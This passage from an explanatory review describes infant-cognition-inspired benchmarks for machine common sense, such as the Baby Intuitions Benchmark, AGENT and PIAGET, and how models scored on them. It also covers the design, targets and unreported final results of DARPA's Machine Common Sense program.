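Dillon and her colleagues ask what a machine with common sense should know first. An infant's early knowledge is limited and abstract, yet a child can build on it in any culture. They argue that a machine meant to become as flexible as an adult might need the same starting point, whether it learns this knowledge or engineers build it in. They also object that most machine learning predicts what people will do, such as what they will click on, without representing why, so it handles new situations poorly. In a statement published by the Association of American Universities, Dillon said that testing infants and AI on the same tasks could improve descriptions of infants' knowledge and suggest ways of giving it to machines.

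The infant study supports only part of this. Three fairly small networks, trained on one kind of animation, failed to learn that goals belong to objects. The benchmark cannot show whether a machine that had this knowledge would go on to develop adult common sense. Models with built-in assumptions about agents provide better evidence that such knowledge is useful, at least for tests of this kind.

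### AGENT and inference from rational planning

At about the same time, Spelke and eight colleagues published another benchmark, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar et al., 2021). Its 8,400 three-dimensional animations show an agent meeting walls, ramps, gaps and doors. Like the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, *AGENT* tests goals and efficient paths. It also tests hidden obstacles, which an observer can infer from an otherwise pointless jump, and the trade-off between effort and reward that Spelke, Liu and others had studied in ten-month-olds. The team checked the videos with adults, not infants.

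Their main model, BIPaCK, works backwards from what an agent does to what it wants, on the assumption that the agent plans rationally. It rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, using simple cubes and spheres, and guesses how much the agent values each object and how costly each movement is. It then looks for the path that maximizes

value of the object reached − total cost of the movements

and gives more weight to guesses whose paths resemble what the agent did during familiarization. Its surprise score is the average distance between the paths it predicts and the one the agent takes in the test.

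Suppose the agent climbs a medium-sized wall to reach object A but gives up when the same wall stands in front of object B. Only A was worth the climb, so the model predicts that the agent will choose A when both objects are equally easy to reach, even though the two objects have never appeared together.

Shu and colleagues compared BIPaCK with a neural network based on the same earlier design as the 2021 networks. When trained on every type of test, BIPaCK scored 96 percent and the network 90, while a single adult scored 91. When the researchers left one type of test out of training at a time, BIPaCK still scored 94 percent, but the network fell to 65. One type compared an agent that went through a wall with one that did not. The network scored 5 percent on this type when it had not trained on it, meaning it nearly always rated going through the wall as less surprising.

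These results suggest that built-in knowledge helps a model handle new situations. But BIPaCK had a physics engine and a planner from the start, and in AGENT's main results both models were given the exact position and category of everything in the scene. Those results therefore don't test whether a model can work these out from video, which is a large part of the problem.

### Later models on the benchmark

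Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to Dillon and Lake's benchmark in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. In their model, HBToM, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × effort), where effort is the total needed to reach the goal if the agent begins with that action, and β describes how efficient the agent is. If reaching the goal takes a total effort of 5 starting with one step and 7 starting with another, an agent with a β of 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to take the step that requires less effort. An agent with a β of 0 moves at random.

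HBToM estimates β and the preferred object separately for each agent from the familiarization videos. It can therefore learn that one agent is inefficient without carrying that estimate over to a new one. Its surprise rises when an agent's goal or efficiency differs from the estimate, or when the model cannot explain the movement at all. It scored 99.7 percent on the goal task and nearly as high on the others.

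However, the model had a lot of help. It received the positions of all the shapes as symbols, along with the rules for moving and using keys. Its designers also wrote in a rule that agents drop goals they cannot reach, and tuned the model's final judgement on synthetic examples. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, left HBToM out of their comparison because of this tuning and because it measures surprise differently. HBToM's success shows that assumptions much like Spelke's principles are sufficient for the benchmark once something else has identified the agents and objects, but it does not show how a machine could learn those assumptions.

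Neural networks have improved less evenly. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right, with the best of the three 2021 scores for comparison. All the models score above 92 percent on efficient paths.

| Task | Best 2021 score | HBToM | Video transformer | Pixel transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 48.3 | 99.7 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 48.5 |
| New agent | 50.3 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 74.9 |
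| Blocked goal | 81.6 | 99.7 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 85.8 |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8 | 96.6 | 29.5 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Tool use (average) | 79.9 | 98.5 | 92.6 | 58.9 | 71.5 |

*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) presents the video transformer. Transformers compare every part of their input with every other part, which should help in relating an agent to an object. This one received only video frames as input, though its training also used the agent's true positions. It was the first neural network to do well on the goal task, but its score of 92.6 percent on the tool-use task is misleading. It usually predicted that the key would vanish at the agent's first step, and often that the barrier would disappear near the end although nobody had used the key. In the training videos, the key was always next to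 the agent, and the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached its goal.

Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, received a list of the shapes in each frame with their types, colours and positions. It did much better than earlier networks on the tasks involving new agents and inefficient agents, but it scored at chance on the goal task. This is odd because a model has to detect an agent's preference before it can link that preference to the agent. One possible reason is that the objects change places throughout the new-agent videos, whereas in the goal task each object stays in about the same place until the test, so IRENE could have failed to distinguish the object from its location.

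A model can score higher on these tasks while matching infants less closely. On the machine version of the inefficient-agent task, a model scores well if it is less surprised by a detour when the agent has taken detours before. But Stojnić and colleagues concluded that infants expect an agent to be efficient whether or not it has taken detours before. If they are right, the video transformer, which scored 29.5 percent, may be closer to infants than HBToM, which scored 96.6 percent, as Hein and Diepold point out about the transformer, their own model. Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE's expectations generally agree with infants' on four tasks, but the infants showed a reliable effect on only one of them.

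Dillon, Lake and two colleagues built the pixel transformer, which learned from images alone, to try out eight harder tasks described in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024). In one pair of tasks, an object moves to another room either in front of the agent or while the agent is away. The model scored 97.5 percent when the agent had seen the move and 2.4 percent when it had not, because it predicted that the agent would go wherever the object was, regardless of what the agent could know. It scored about 60 percent on whether an agent would approach one that had helped it or avoid one that had hindered it. It scored near or below chance on the other four tasks.

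### Language and multimodal models

The evidence on large language and multimodal models comes from related tests, not the benchmark. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave models images and questions from experiments on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus performed clearly above chance in two of the three areas, but no model reached human level in any of them.

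In a much larger study, *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models on 12 abilities taken from developmental psychology. The models did worse on basic abilities than on advanced ones, and increasing model size improved the basic abilities less, or not at all. In a controlled test that the researchers call Concept Hacking, larger models relied more on shortcuts instead of coming closer to core knowledge. This fits Dillon's view that machines can acquire sophisticated skills without an infant's foundations. But both studies used models now well behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Giving the original videos to a recent model that produces a surprise score, as V-JEPA does, would be a more direct test.

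Two newer projects connect language models with this research. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns infant and child experiments into written tasks for small language models trained on the kind of language children hear. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) uses language models to build models of rational agents for each situation. If this works widely, researchers would have to build less by hand than they did for HBToM.

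## DARPA's Machine Common Sense program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark as part of its Machine Common Sense program. Several teams in the program tried to give machines the common sense of an 18-month-old child, and others built tests to see whether the first group had succeeded.

DARPA began the program with a call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), which described the lack of common sense as perhaps the biggest barrier between narrow AI and more general AI. Researchers had worked on the problem for decades. Some had written out everyday knowledge as logical rules, which failed because real situations rarely fit exact definitions. Others had extracted such knowledge from the Web, but their systems could do little more than look up answers. DARPA thought the problem was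 worth another attempt because machine learning had improved and psychologists could now map what children know at different ages.

### Core knowledge as a specification

A table in the call for proposals, headed "Theory of Core Knowledge", lists Spelke's six systems as domains. DARPA describes geometry as covering shapes and their uses, which is closer to what she called forms in her 2022 book. Eleven of the call's 38 references are papers that Spelke wrote or co-wrote, including the rotating-screen study.

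DARPA chose objects, agents and places as the domains to model. It charted what children can do in each domain between birth and 18 months, and expected the models to have an 18-month-old's abilities after four years. The models did not have to acquire these abilities in the order children do. DARPA warned that both the ages and the grouping of abilities were uncertain.

The agency also noted that psychologists disagree about the theory. Some regard the domains as distinct and fairly independent systems, while others think they interact from the beginning of life. According to DARPA, both sides accept that these abilities appear early and support later learning, which is enough agreement for engineering. Teams could build knowledge into their models, have them learn everything from scratch, or do something in between.

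The research groups took different approaches. Tenenbaum's group at MIT used its game-engine approach, as Tenenbaum, Saxe and Schulz explained in *Developing Intelligence Mission* (2022). *Detecting Anomalies in Object Appearance and Motion Dynamics* describes a system that tracks objects and applies rules to decide whether they are behaving normally. Alison Gopnik's laboratory at Berkeley was more interested in how children learn, and she wrote in APS's *Presidential Column* that it aimed to give AI some of children's learning abilities.

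Two of Spelke's critics also took part. Karen Adolph, who questioned what looking times can show, belonged to a team that received nearly $9 million, according to Oregon State University's *OSU receives nearly $9 million to make machines learn like toddlers* (2020). David Moore, who objects to calling knowledge "core", helped design the tests. Members of the program also held a workshop, *The Origins of Common Sense in Humans and Machines* (2020), where their questions included what infants have built in and how separate the systems are. The program was not a test of Spelke's theory, because a model would have counted as a success whether it learned about objects from scratch or its designers had written in her principles.

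### Levels and targets

DARPA wanted tests at three levels:

- Expectation: the machine watches an event and gives a surprise signal, which evaluators compare with infants' reactions.
- Learning from experience: the machine encounters a new object, agent or place and has to learn its properties.
- Problem solving: the machine has to complete a task.

The targets became harder each year. Each figure in the table is the percentage of milestones (the abilities on DARPA's chart) on which a model should match human performance.

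| Year | Expectation | Learning from experience | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | – | – |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 for objects, 50 for agents and places | 50 |

DARPA said these figures described the pace it expected and that it did not intend to drop teams for missing them. The targets fell short of DARPA's stated aim, because a model could meet all of them and still fail half of the problem-solving milestones for an 18-month-old.

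Matching human performance is also hard to define at the level of expectation. On four of the six tasks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, infants did not look reliably longer at one ending than the other. A machine that scored both endings as equally surprising would match the infants, but that would not demonstrate common sense.

### Learning common sense from the Web

A parallel strand of the program dealt with general knowledge. Its teams were to build a system that learned by reading the Web, "like a research librarian", and knew what an average American adult knew in 2018. They could use any technique and did not need a psychologist on the team. The Allen Institute for AI provided five sets of questions, on topics such as what is likely to happen next in a scene, how people use everyday objects and how they behave towards each other. The target was 50 percent correct in the first year,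 rising by ten points a year to 80 percent in the fourth.

In a progress report, DARPA (2022) said that researchers in this strand were building a large store of machine-written facts and training a system on videos to forecast people's actions up to 30 seconds ahead.

Language models soon made much of this unnecessary. By 2023 they had come close to the maximum score on HellaSwag, a harder successor to one of the five question sets, according to Codesota's *Commonsense Reasoning*, a page that tracks benchmark results. They did this without a separate store of facts. But high scores may not mean very much. *Context-rich evaluation of machine common sense* argues that the usual tests are too narrow and were designed for an earlier generation of models. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues tested 147 people, GPT-4o and three smaller OpenAI models on short stories about physical and social situations.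 The people generally did better, especially at inferring what objects are for and what people intend. Those models are now old, so the gap may have closed.

DARPA had assumed that a machine would learn facts from reading and learn about objects and agents from experience like a child's. Models that learn from text, images and video together do not fit this division. Researchers have also given them tests from both strands. *GRASP* (2023), for example, uses videos based on infant studies by Spelke and Baillargeon to test language models that can process video.

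The division still makes some sense, because a model that can answer written questions about a ball may not detect when one vanishes from a video. DARPA observed that people seldom state the obvious. If so, text could be a poor source of what infants know, although language models have learned far more from it than DARPA expected in 2018.

### Twenty-four versions of one event

The systems modelled on children were first evaluated with IntPhys. Another group then developed a broader set of tests called PIAGET, with a grant of about $2 million, according to Moore's CV. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) explains how the tests work, using one on continuity as its main example.

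In this test, an object crosses a room. In the plausible scenes, it moves without interruption. In the implausible scenes, it vanishes partway and reappears a moment later where it would have been by then. The team varied four things:

- Movement: the object goes straight across, goes straight while moving nearer or farther away, or flies through the air in an arc.
- Plausibility: the movement is continuous or interrupted.
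- Occlusion: the object is in view throughout, or two screens hide parts of its path.
- Familiarity: the teams could train their systems on this object, or the object is new.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells. In scenes with screens, the screens first lift to show that nothing is behind them. In the implausible version, the object never appears in the gap between the screens, as in PLATO's continuity test. For each of its tests, the team made 50 sets of videos, varying details such as wall colour and floor texture between sets but not within them.

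Psychologists call this a factorial design and use it to compare cells that differ in only one respect. A single overall score would hide such differences. Suppose one system gets every scene with straight movement right but only a quarter of the scenes with an arc, for an overall score of 75 percent. Another system that gets three-quarters of the scenes right in every cell has the same score, but its developers have a different problem to fix.

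The cells also separate noticing that an object has vanished in plain view from remembering an object while a screen hides it, two abilities that an average would combine.

In the PIAGET test of object permanence, some objects vanish from where they should be and others appear from nowhere. Infants are more likely to notice a disappearance, while adults are more likely to notice an appearance. Unlike its average score, a system's errors could therefore show whether it resembles an infant or an adult.

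Moore and colleagues gave the teams software for generating practice scenes, but it could produce only plausible ones and left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements used in the test. They wanted to put the systems in the same position as infants, who come to a laboratory with plenty of experience of the world but none of the experiment. The restriction also made it harder to train a system to recognise the particular tricks in the test, although teams could still train on any other data, including impossible scenes of their own.

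### The bias towards "implausible"

Moore and colleagues describe general patterns in the results rather than scores for each system. On plausible scenes, the systems did better on average when nothing hid the object and when it moved in a straight line rather than an arc. Some systems handled new objects better than other systems did.

All of the systems were more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than the other way round. The team had found this bias in every test of object knowledge it had run so far. It did not establish the cause, but the effect of the screens suggests that the systems lost track of objects behind them and then judged the objects' normal reappearance implausible.

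Such a bias can distort a system's score. Suppose a test has 100 implausible scenes and 100 plausible ones, and half of the plausible ones include screens. A system gives every implausible scene a surprise score of 8, every plausible scene with screens a 6 and every other plausible scene a 2. If it calls anything above 5 implausible, it gets all the implausible scenes right but rejects 50 plausible ones, so it classifies 75 percent of the scenes correctly. With a threshold of 7, it would classify them all correctly. The system could already tell the two kinds of scene apart, and the poor score came from where its designers had set the threshold.

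The bias can also make a system look better than it is. A system that labels every scene implausible would get all 100 implausible scenes right, like the system above, even though it cannot distinguish them from plausible ones. A researcher who counted only the violations each system detected could not tell the two systems apart. To correct for this, Moore and colleagues included scenes in which very little happens and measured how often each system labeled them plausible.

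PLATO and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark avoid the problem by comparing surprise between matched videos. If a system's surprise is too high for every video, the excess largely cancels out. But a robot that sees a cup disappear has no matched video. It has to judge whether that single event is strange, so the bias is a fault in practical use.

### Machines that act

By 2022 the PIAGET team had eight tests of expectation, and it planned to have about 40 tests of various kinds by the end of the program. The team's list of 22 concepts included some of what DARPA had left out when it chose three of the six domains. For example, the team put comparisons of quantity under "objects" and a preference for those who help others under "agents".

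Many of the new tests required the machine to act. In one, it sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and has to go to the correct side of the room. This is closer to Piaget's method than to the rotating-screen study. Using both methods is useful because they can give different results even in children. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a barrier, yet two-year-olds who have to find a falling object reach below the barrier, as if it could not stop the fall.

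Robotics researchers still use this kind of test. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a simulated robot briefly sees a ball under one of two raised, upside-down mugs before both mugs drop and hide it. Other tasks require it to pick up an object that is behind, underneath or inside something else.

The robot demonstrations that DARPA announced in June 2022 had less to do with infants' knowledge. At Berkeley, researchers trained a four-legged robot in simulation to adapt its walk to changing ground without using cameras. An Oregon State team taught Cassie, a two-legged robot, to carry shifting loads such as sloshing liquid. Before this training, Cassie had fallen over immediately. Robots with a grasping method from the University of Utah picked up unfamiliar objects more than 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for existing methods.

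These are good robotics results, but none tests whether a machine expects hidden objects to persist or people to pursue goals. Howard Shrobe, who then managed the program, described what was missing more broadly, telling C4ISRNET that AI systems "don't understand a great deal that all of us sort of just know" (*DARPA adding common sense to battlefield robots*, 2022).

### No published final scores

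In November 2022, more than three years after the program's planned start, Tenenbaum said that AI had not reached the level of a one-and-a-half-year-old child. He added that no robot could decide to stack some cups, get it wrong and work out how to fix it, as a toddler does. His group had made most of its progress on what a child starts with and much less on how a child learns, which was a large gap because DARPA's second level of testing was about learning.

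DARPA planned for the program to run for four years from June 2019, though Moore and colleagues expected it to end in 2024. No public result shows whether any team met the targets. DARPA's page about the program, *MCS*, describes its aims but not its results. The 2022 paper on PIAGET is the most informative public account of how the systems performed, but it covers only part of the program.

Moore later gave a talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, that he called a "post-mortem evaluation" of the program. In the abstract, he promised to discuss weaknesses of current AI that the program had exposed, but he did not name them.

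He also discussed the program with the journalist John Markoff in *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Human Centered. In their summary, the producers describe a baby's common sense as the ability to generalise to new situations without language or further training, and say that tools built on language models lack it. That may have been right in 2025, but the published PIAGET results cannot establish it, because they come from systems built by the program's own teams. The PIAGET team has made its test scenes public, so other researchers can try them on newer models.
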